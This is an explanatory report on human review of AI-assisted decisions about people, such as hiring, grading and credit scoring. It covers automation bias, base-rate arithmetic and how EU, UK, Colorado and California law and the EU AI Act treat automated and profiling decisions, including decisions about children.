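# Human Review of AI-Assisted Decisions About People, and Automation Bias

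## What human review is and why it can fail

Organisations use AI systems to help make decisions about individual people, such as which job applicants to interview, which pupils need extra help and which patients a hospital should see first. Human review means that a person checks the system's output, either before the organisation acts on it or afterwards, when someone complains. Many laws and internal policies rely on that check to catch the system's mistakes. An *AI-assisted decision* is a decision about a person in which a human receives a score, rank, grade, label or written assessment from an AI system. The organisation that builds the system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*.

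Adding a person to the process does little by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that how well oversight works depends largely on its design and on how people carry it out. Some of the difficulty comes from how people treat automated advice, but some is arithmetic and would remain even if the reviewer were perfectly attentive.

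### Before the decision, after it, or not at all

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the joint guidance of Europe's data protection authorities, use an online loan application to show the different roles a person can have in a decision. If an algorithm decides whether to grant the loan and the answer goes straight to the applicant, the decision is *solely automated*, which means it has no meaningful human involvement, whether or not a person formally signs it. If software produces a profile of the applicant and a bank employee then decides, the decision is AI-assisted. *Meaningful human involvement* is active review by someone able and authorised to change the outcome before it takes effect.

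A person can also review a solely automated decision after it is made, at the request of the person affected. This is called *human intervention*. For example, if an algorithm refuses a loan and the applicant objects, an employee looks at the case again. Such review cannot replace a check on every case, because it reaches only people who know about the decision and object to it.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, has given people safeguards against solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The safeguards apply to a *significant decision*, which has a legal effect on a person or an effect of similar weight, such as losing a job or a school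 place. They do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if the AI's output strongly influenced the result, so someone who loses out in an AI-assisted decision depends heavily on the review having been real. Huq argues that common law also requires public authorities to inquire into whether the system itself is suitable and reliable, not just into the facts of the case.

An AI-assisted decision can become a solely automated one without any change to the software. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to rate people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool, which raised concerns that it had in effect become the decision-maker.

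The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found the same drift in recruitment. Most employers told it they used scoring tools only to support decisions. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on candidates labelled "green", looks at some of the "amber" ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the "red" rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button, while a "green" candidate in the same round may have had a proper review.

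### What the reviewer has to go on

Most of the outputs that reach a reviewer come from *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as performance, behaviour or reliability. The Article 29 Working Party notes that an automated decision need not involve profiling if it is, for example, a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, but that it does if the fine varies with the driver's habits over time.

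The simplest output is a label or a score. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories using their symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators. Recruitment tools produce "fit" scores from applications and skills tests, using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability, and may present the scores as a ranking or as traffic-light colours. Some reviewers see the candidate's answers and CV beside the score, but a reviewer who sees only a 62 out of 100 has no evidence to check it against. The ICO points out that profiling always carries a margin of error and that a pattern across a large population may not hold for one member of it, so some scores will be wrong. A reviewer using an alerting system sees even less, because the system shows only the cases it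 flags.

Reviewers may now also be given assessments written by language models, such as a summary of an interview or comments on an essay. These often include reasons, which a reviewer can check against the file, but they also contain many separate claims, any of which may be false. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that generated text can contain subtle errors. They also cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. A reviewer who edits a fluent draft could drift towards agreeing with it in the same way.

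### From French data law to the GDPR

The legal idea is much older than these tools. Article 2 of France's data protection law of January 1978 set two rules on computer profiles (final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977). Judges could not base a court decision involving an appraisal of human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. A human reviewer could therefore make a profile usable for a ministry or an employer, but not for a judge. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation relied on against them.

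Few countries had a rule against basing decisions about people solely on automated processing until the EU adopted one in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, according to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000). Article 15 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated evaluation of matters such as work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission wanted people to have a part in decisions about them, rather than have institutions judge them on their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that a machine's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it.

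That fear does not fit the rule well, because a person who gives a machine's result too much weight is still involved in the decision. A right against *solely* automated decisions covers this case only if "solely" is read loosely. Bygrave favoured such a reading and thought the right should apply where a decision is formally attributed to a person but nobody actively assessed the automated result before it became final.

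Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the later steps. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the directive's rule and adds an explicit mention of profiling. The Article 29 Working Party advised that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with a rule, in force since February 2026, that generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive categories of data.

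### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the 1990s psychologists were studying the Commission's worry in aircraft cockpits. The aviation industry had automated flight systems to reduce human error, and nuclear power plants were becoming more automated too. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments from that decade, Skitka argued that decision aids also created new kinds of error. She and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier used the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong automated advice, and an *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

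In one of the experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen.

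Blind faith does not explain this very well, because the students thought the aid was about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can raise average performance and still cause errors that people working alone would rarely make, so a good overall result is weak evidence that anyone is checking.

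Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary of the term "over-reliance" because it can mislead organisations about the causes of these errors. They argue that the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all the mechanisms behind them.

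A reviewer may also notice a mistake and let it stand. The EDPS observes that people may avoid an *override*, a decision to depart from the system's output, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Other reviewers have no power to override the system. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

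Reviewers can also show *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting automated advice that is right or trusting it less than equally good human advice. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, discusses rejection on principle alongside blind acceptance and warns that human intervention can make a system's results worse. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good review unless somebody also knows how many of the overrides were correct.

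### One thousand pupils

Suppose a school authority uses a tool to identify pupils who are likely to fail. Of 1,000 pupils, 100 will fail without help. The tool flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 pupils are *false flags*, meaning people a system wrongly flags. The 20 are *missed cases*, meaning people it should have flagged but did not. Of the 170 flags, 80 (47%) are right.

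That figure surprises people, because the tool finds four out of five failing pupils and wrongly flags only one in ten of the rest. The explanation is the *base rate*, the share of all pupils who will fail. One tenth of a large group (900) is more than four fifths of a small one (100). As a formula, with *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of failing pupils that the tool finds and *f* for the share of other pupils that it wrongly flags:

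share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47

If 300 of the 1,000 pupils were going to fail, the same tool would produce 240 right flags and 70 wrong ones, so 77% of its flags would be right. If only 20 were going to fail, it would produce 16 right flags and 98 wrong ones, and only 14% would be right. A provider's test results from one group of pupils can therefore badly mislead a reviewer working with a different group about how far to trust a flag.

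Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The tool classifies 890 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, or 89%, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly, or 90%.

The reviewer, of course, does not have the table. At the start of the year the reviewer has 170 names and nothing to show which 80 are right, so each flag needs testing against other evidence, such as attendance, recent work or what a teacher knows. What remains uncorrected depends on how the reviewer goes about it:

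| What the reviewer does | False flags left | Missed cases left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts every output | 90 | 20 |
| Sees only the flags and judges each one perfectly | 0 | 20 |
| Sees only the flags, rejects half of the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones | 45 | 40 |
| Rejects every flag | 0 | 100 |

A reviewer who accepts everything leaves all 110 errors in place, as if there were no reviewer. The 90 false flags become errors of commission, and the 20 missed cases become errors of omission.

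A reviewer who judges every flag correctly removes all the false flags but does nothing for the 20 missed pupils, because their names are not on the list. Someone who sees only flags can only remove pupils from the list, so the number of missed cases can rise but never fall. With the more ordinary reviewer in the third row, total errors fall from 110 to 85, but the number of failing pupils without help doubles from 20 to 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a struggling pupil than to offer help to one who does not need it.

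The same problem arises in recruitment with the labels reversed. The manager reads the files of high scorers and doesn't open the file of a capable applicant labelled "red".

To find the 20 pupils, a reviewer must look beyond the tool's flags, for example by taking referrals from teachers or reading the files of unflagged pupils. There are 830 of those files, nearly five times the number of flags, and only about one in 42 belongs to a pupil who will fail. A random sample of 83 would contain two of the missed pupils on average. Following up on the sample could be enough to show that the tool misses people and give a rough idea of how many, but the other 18 would still go without help.

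## Finding out whether the law counts a decision as automated

An employer can be issuing solely automated decisions without realising it, like the one whose hiring manager only glanced at the "red" candidates. Under most privacy laws, three questions settle the matter:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it a significant decision?
3. Did a human take a meaningful part in it before it took effect?

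The first two questions are usually quick to answer, and a "no" to either ends the inquiry. The third is harder. If the answer is "no", the EU prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, the UK mostly permits it with safeguards, and California requires notices and often a way to opt out. Colorado's law depends instead on whether the system's output influenced the decision, and its new rules presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the output. The EU AI Act adds separate duties that depend on what the system is for, so having a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the Act.

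### The EU: a prohibition with three exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. An employer would therefore find it hard to argue that rejecting an applicant is too minor to be covered.

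Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) is stricter about *special category data*, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on this data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, suitable safeguards must be in place.

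The Article 29 Working Party read the provision as a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that somebody has to claim. On that reading, set out in guidelines (WP251) adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, an organisation breaks the law as soon as it takes a decision outside the exceptions, even if nobody complains. *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary of the 2017 draft by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the regulators also wanted "necessary" for a contract to be read narrowly. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, but an employer with 200 would find that harder to argue.

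On the third question, the regulators wanted the reviewer to have the power to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, another law firm's summary. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the regulators' stance against fabricated human involvement but asked for a firmer line between AI-assisted and solely automated decisions. In the hard cases, an employee formally makes the decision but has little information besides the profile and nearly always follows it.

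### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

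The Court disagreed, holding that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated profiling, so the Court treated the "solely automated" condition as met. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. When a recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The Court also confirmed that this prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

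The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally did not have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, found it less clear that a credit score can be a decision, and pointed out that the Court relied on the referring court's account of how lenders behave. The same score could therefore fall under Article 22 when one client uses it but not when another does, depending on client habits that the seller may never see. The ruling also left OQ's own case open. The German court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes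 two data processing practices* (2023).

For an organisation that receives scores, the ruling makes the pattern of decisions more important than whether a person signed each one. An employer that rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50 will find it hard to show that the score did not determine the outcome. How the reasoning applies to a tool that the employer runs itself is less certain, because the Court was worried that dividing the process between separate companies could leave neither responsible. But an employer that controls both the score and the rejection cannot shift responsibility to another company, so the only question left is whether its own staff took a meaningful part in the decision.

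### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the three questions but changed the rules that depend on the answers. An organisation no longer needs to fit a significant automated decision into one of three exceptions, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. Four articles replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Article 22A contains the definitions, Article 22B the remaining restrictions and Article 22C the safeguards for people affected. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect.

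The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) gives the most detailed reading of these articles. On the first question, it distinguishes evaluating a person from applying a rule that a human has already set. When a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop has made the decision. A lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property leaves the decision to the system. By the same reasoning, a requirement that applicants hold a driving licence is the employer's rule, but a match score is an evaluation.

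The ICO lists areas where a decision may have a significant effect, including money, jobs, health, education, housing and reputation. Film recommendations usually don't have one. The same kind of decision can affect some people greatly and others hardly at all, and an organisation that cannot reliably tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone.

On the third question, the draft guidance requires meaningful human involvement in every decision, so a manager who spot-checks one rejection in ten is not meaningfully involved in the other nine. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

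Unlike the EU text, Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Heavy reliance on profiling does not make a decision solely automated, but the ICO warns that reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge. In one of its workplace examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. The involvement is meaningful because the manager can check whether the employee was late. In another, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result. Adding a manager would help less there, because there is no simple record to check the prediction against.

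The old approach still applies to special category data. Under Article 22B, an organisation may base a significant automated decision entirely or partly on such data only if the person explicitly consents or the decision meets two requirements. It must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. The word "partly" matters in recruitment because applications can reveal a disability or a religion, and a tool may use that information. Organisations also cannot make significant automated decisions on the basis of *recognised legitimate interests*, which are pre-approved public-interest purposes that do not require the usual balancing against people's rights.

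The guidance was still a draft on 17 August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). Consultation had closed on 29 May, and the regulator had promised a final version for the summer. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, including a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Until then, the draft guidance shows how the regulator is likely to read the law, but the binding rules are in the articles themselves.

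### Colorado: if the reviewer saw the score, it counted

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The bill can therefore cover a tool even if a person always makes the decision. Its main duties apply from 1 January 2027.

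The Colorado law's equivalent of a significant decision is a *consequential decision*, which concerns someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Job applicants and employees count as consumers. The specific exclusions include classroom personalisation and routine student support that does not materially influence a consequential decision. The ICO, by contrast, lists personalised learning as something that may have a significant effect, so the same classroom software could raise the question in the UK but not in Colorado.

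The statute covers a system if it *materially influences* a consequential decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

Proving that a score affected an outcome is difficult for anyone outside the organisation. The state attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, deal with this through a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, an output such as a rank or score is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making. The deployer can rebut the presumption, but it needs evidence. Relevant evidence includes:

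- an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- enough time to carry out that review;
- authority and subject expertise on the part of the person deciding;
- a decision that went against the output.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

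This differs from the EU and UK approach even where the result is the same. Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review" as something a person can request after an adverse outcome. A tool falls outside the law beforehand if there is proof that its output did not materially influence the decision. The last item on the list is weak evidence by itself because an override may be wrong.

The presumption was contested while the rules were in draft. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reported in August that the attorney general's office was consulting on two versions, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The objection has some force,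 because the statute requires an effect on the outcome and a reviewer can see a score without acting on it. But the statute names scoring and ranking as ways to affect an outcome, and only the employer can record what its reviewers did.

Enforcement may not start on the first day. Staney notes that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge to the law by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that this phrase is undefined and that the statement does not bind future enforcement.

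### California: a narrower definition

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

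A tool falls under the California rules only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that no human takes a real part in turning its output into a significant decision. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand the output and how to use it, weigh it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently as a result. A business that meets all three conditions is outside the rules. Employers have most reason to buy ranking software when thousands of people apply online for a few posts, but the law firm Littler points out that meeting the conditions may be impractical in those cases.

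A business covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the technology on them and, if they ask, explain afterwards how it used the output. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for hiring and admissions, where the business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to perform and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The notice requirements still apply. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a single notice can cover both a CV-screening tool and one that analyses an applicant's voice and facial expressions.

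### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies alongside the GDPR. Apart from the uses it bans, the Act regulates *high-risk systems* most strictly. These are AI systems for uses that the Act lists, and Annex III contains most of the uses relevant here, including admitting students, evaluating learning outcomes, filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring workers' performance. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

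These duties apply no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the files. Complying with them does not make a decision lawful under the GDPR, so an employer that uses a fully compliant system to reject people automatically could still breach Article 22.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems in the listed uses from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A program that puts CVs into a common format could qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling, is always high-risk. The likely reason is that the exemptions are for work done around a judgement about a person, and profiling is such a judgement. A match score evaluates an applicant's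 likely performance, so its provider cannot call it preparatory on the grounds that a recruiter makes the final choice.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would tie the start of these duties to the availability of technical standards and other support. The duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council dropped the link and agreed on those two dates as fixed ones. A deployer should check the amending regulation in the EU's Official Journal before relying on either new date.

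The package would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions in the same three situations as now. This would mainly end the argument over whether Article 22 is a right or a prohibition. The Commission also proposed specifying that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This could matter more, because it would undercut WP251's narrow reading of necessity, under which having a human alternative counts against the organisation. In October 2026, Rijo still gave the existing text as the law and described the Commission as having "tried" to change the regulators' reading. Organisations therefore have to work with Article 22 as it stands, and penalties under it can be heavy, as Uber's €825 million fine shows.

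### One recruiter and one match score

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a sales job. A tool gives each applicant a match score out of 100 and ranks them. The recruiter reads the 40 highest-ranked files with the scores beside them, interviews eight people and hires one. The other 160 applicants receive a rejection without anyone opening their files. One applicant scored 84, had an interview and did not get the job. Another scored 41 and was among the 160.

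| Regime | Scored 84, interviewed, rejected | Scored 41, rejected unread |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Outside Article 22 if the review was real | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR | Outside the rules on automated decisions if the review was real | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted if special category data played a part |
| Colorado | Covered unless the employer can prove an independent review | Covered, with no review to offer as proof |
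| California | Outside the rules if the recruiter meets the three-part test | Covered if the business passes a threshold, though the hiring exception may remove the opt-out |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system, once the duties apply | High-risk system, once the duties apply |

Decisions made with the same tool on the same day therefore fall into different legal categories. An employer that asks only whether its *system* is automated will miss this, because the category depends on what happened to each applicant, except under the AI Act.

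The rejection of the applicant who scored 41 counts as an automated decision under all four regimes, but the employer's obligations differ. In the EU, the employer needs an exception, and 200 applications are probably too few to make automatic rejection necessary. In the UK, it can reject applicants automatically if it provides the safeguards. California and Colorado both require notice, and Colorado also requires the employer to explain, within 30 days of the rejection, what part the tool played.

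Colorado explicitly places the burden of proof on the employer. The GDPR comes close to doing the same, because the CJEU says an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles, and the ICO wants a record of how the human was involved. An employer that kept no notes of its interview with the applicant who scored 84 could have reviewed the applicant properly and still be unable to show it.

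The case is harder if the recruiter opens all 200 files but spends 20 seconds on each, with the score at the top of the screen, and rejects almost everyone below 50. The SCHUFA reasoning still points towards an automated decision because the score determines nearly every outcome. In the UK, the question would be whether the recruiter really considered the relevant information, given how heavily the process relies on profiling. In Colorado, the employer would have to show that 20 seconds was the time reasonably necessary, and in California that the recruiter analysed anything besides the score. None of these tests sets a minimum time, but an employer whose recruiter almost never departs from the score would have a weak case under all of them.

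Replacing the score with a written summary can also change whether the law applies. Colorado excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. In hiring and similar decisions, its exclusion for summaries applies only if the system does not produce a recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A language model that lists an applicant's previous jobs would probably qualify for the exclusion. If it adds that the applicant "seems a weak fit for a client-facing role", it has made an inference about the person, and a recruiter who reads that sentence is in much the same position as one who sees a score.

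## Deciding whether a child may be profiled, classified or predicted

Neither the EU nor the UK bans all profiling of children. A school must ask the same three questions about a decision as an employer, but it is more likely to find the decision significant. The ICO notes in its draft guidance that a decision with little impact on most people can have a significant effect on a child, and it lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant. The EU AI Act does ban a few uses of AI, with or without a human reviewer.

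The table shows how EU law treats the decisions that schools and public bodies most often face. "Restricted" means the organisation needs an exception in data protection law. The UK has not adopted the AI Act's bans, and it permits most of the restricted decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

| Decision | Banned | Restricted | Allowed with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Inferring emotions from face or voice | Final grades that nobody reviews | Suggested marks that a teacher checks and can change |
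| Admission | Inferring emotions in a test or interview | Automatic rejection | Scores that staff weigh against the whole application |
| Streaming by ability | Inferring interest or boredom from faces | Automatic placement in a lower set | A suggested level that a teacher checks |
| Exam monitoring | Inferring anxiety from face or voice | Automatic disqualification | Alerts that a person checks against the recording |
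| Predicting failure or dropout | Using inferred emotions as an input | Automatic removal from a course | Flags that lead staff to offer help |
| Flagging a welfare risk | Unjustified harmful treatment based on unrelated data | Automatic refusal of a benefit or service | Flags that a trained worker investigates |
| Flagging a crime risk | Predicting offences solely from profiling or personality | Police decisions that nobody reviews | Support for a human assessment based on facts about a crime |

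### What the GDPR says about children

The GDPR's recitals guide how courts read it but cannot create a prohibition by themselves. Recitals 38 and 71 matter most here. Recital 38, quoted in SCL's *ICO reports on use of children’s data in financial services sector* (2025), says that children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. It singles out marketing and the creation of personality or user profiles. Recital 71 says that solely automated decisions with significant effects "should not concern a child".

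Article 22 does not mention children, so the Article 29 Working Party did not read recital 71 as an absolute ban. It recommended that organisations should not, as a rule, use the exceptions in Article 22 to justify such decisions about children, but accepted that some might be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare.

The exceptions rarely suit a school. A state school usually has no contract with its pupils, and consent means little when the school has power over the child and the child may not understand the request. The main remaining exception is a national law that authorises the decision. It is simpler for a teacher to make the decision, with enough time and information to disagree with the system.

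The position of the UK regulator, the ICO, has been fairly stable. The checklist in its *Children and the UK GDPR* (2018) said that organisations should not "usually" make significant decisions about children solely by automated means. The current version of the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* says that organisations can profile children and make automated decisions about them, but should avoid doing so "wherever possible". The ICO updated its guidance on children on 15 May 2026 to reflect the UK's new rules on automated decisions, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

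An organisation that wants to profile children must first complete a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. If it finds a high risk to children that it cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. It needs the assessment even if a teacher makes every final decision, because the requirement covers profiling as well as solely automated decisions.

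If the decision is solely automated and significant, the safeguards must also work for a child. In an ICO example, a council system uses household information to decide whether a child qualifies for free school meals. That decision has a legal effect because the law entitles some children to the meals. An eight-year-old who receives a dense letter can make little use of the right to contest the decision, so the council would need to explain it to a parent as well.

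The safeguards and the limits on special category data are binding law. The "wherever possible" wording is guidance, but a school that ignored it would need a good explanation. A statutory code on AI is planned, and Mondaq reports that the regulator is working with the government on regulations that would require a code for educational technology.

### High-risk uses in education

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists four uses in education as high-risk, at every level from nursery to vocational training:

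- deciding who gets into an institution or which one they are assigned to;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a pupil learns next;
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access;
- monitoring pupils for prohibited behaviour during tests.

These cover admission, grading, streaming and exam monitoring. None is banned, and the human oversight described earlier will apply to all of them once the duties start (December 2027 under the agreed postponement). The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18, and a public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

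The list does not mention dropout prediction. A tool that predicts failure from a pupil's marks and then changes what the pupil is taught probably evaluates learning outcomes. It is less clear whether a tool that only prompts a phone call to the parents of a pupil who is often absent does so. If a tool falls under the list, it is always high-risk, because predicting how a pupil will do is profiling.

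### Emotion inference and two other bans

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban protects teachers and other staff as well as pupils.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban on emotion recognition to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, gives three examples of banned uses: a school that uses emotion recognition in admission tests, an employer that uses it in recruitment, and a call centre that tracks its employees' anger. The call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions. A system that infers a pupil's mood from a written essay is outside the ban because text is not biometric data.

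Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that software may detect that someone is smiling but may not infer that the person is happy. Exam software may therefore track where a student is looking, to detect hidden notes, but may not report that the student seems anxious.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that detects them needs no exception. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Medical" means something like therapy, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so neither covers general monitoring of stress. A school could not justify a classroom camera that detects unhappy pupils by calling it a wellbeing measure.

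Two of the Act's other bans can apply to children. The first is on *social scoring*, which includes using people's behaviour or characteristics to treat them badly in an unrelated setting. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of benefit fraud from unconnected data such as ethnic origin. The second is on using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

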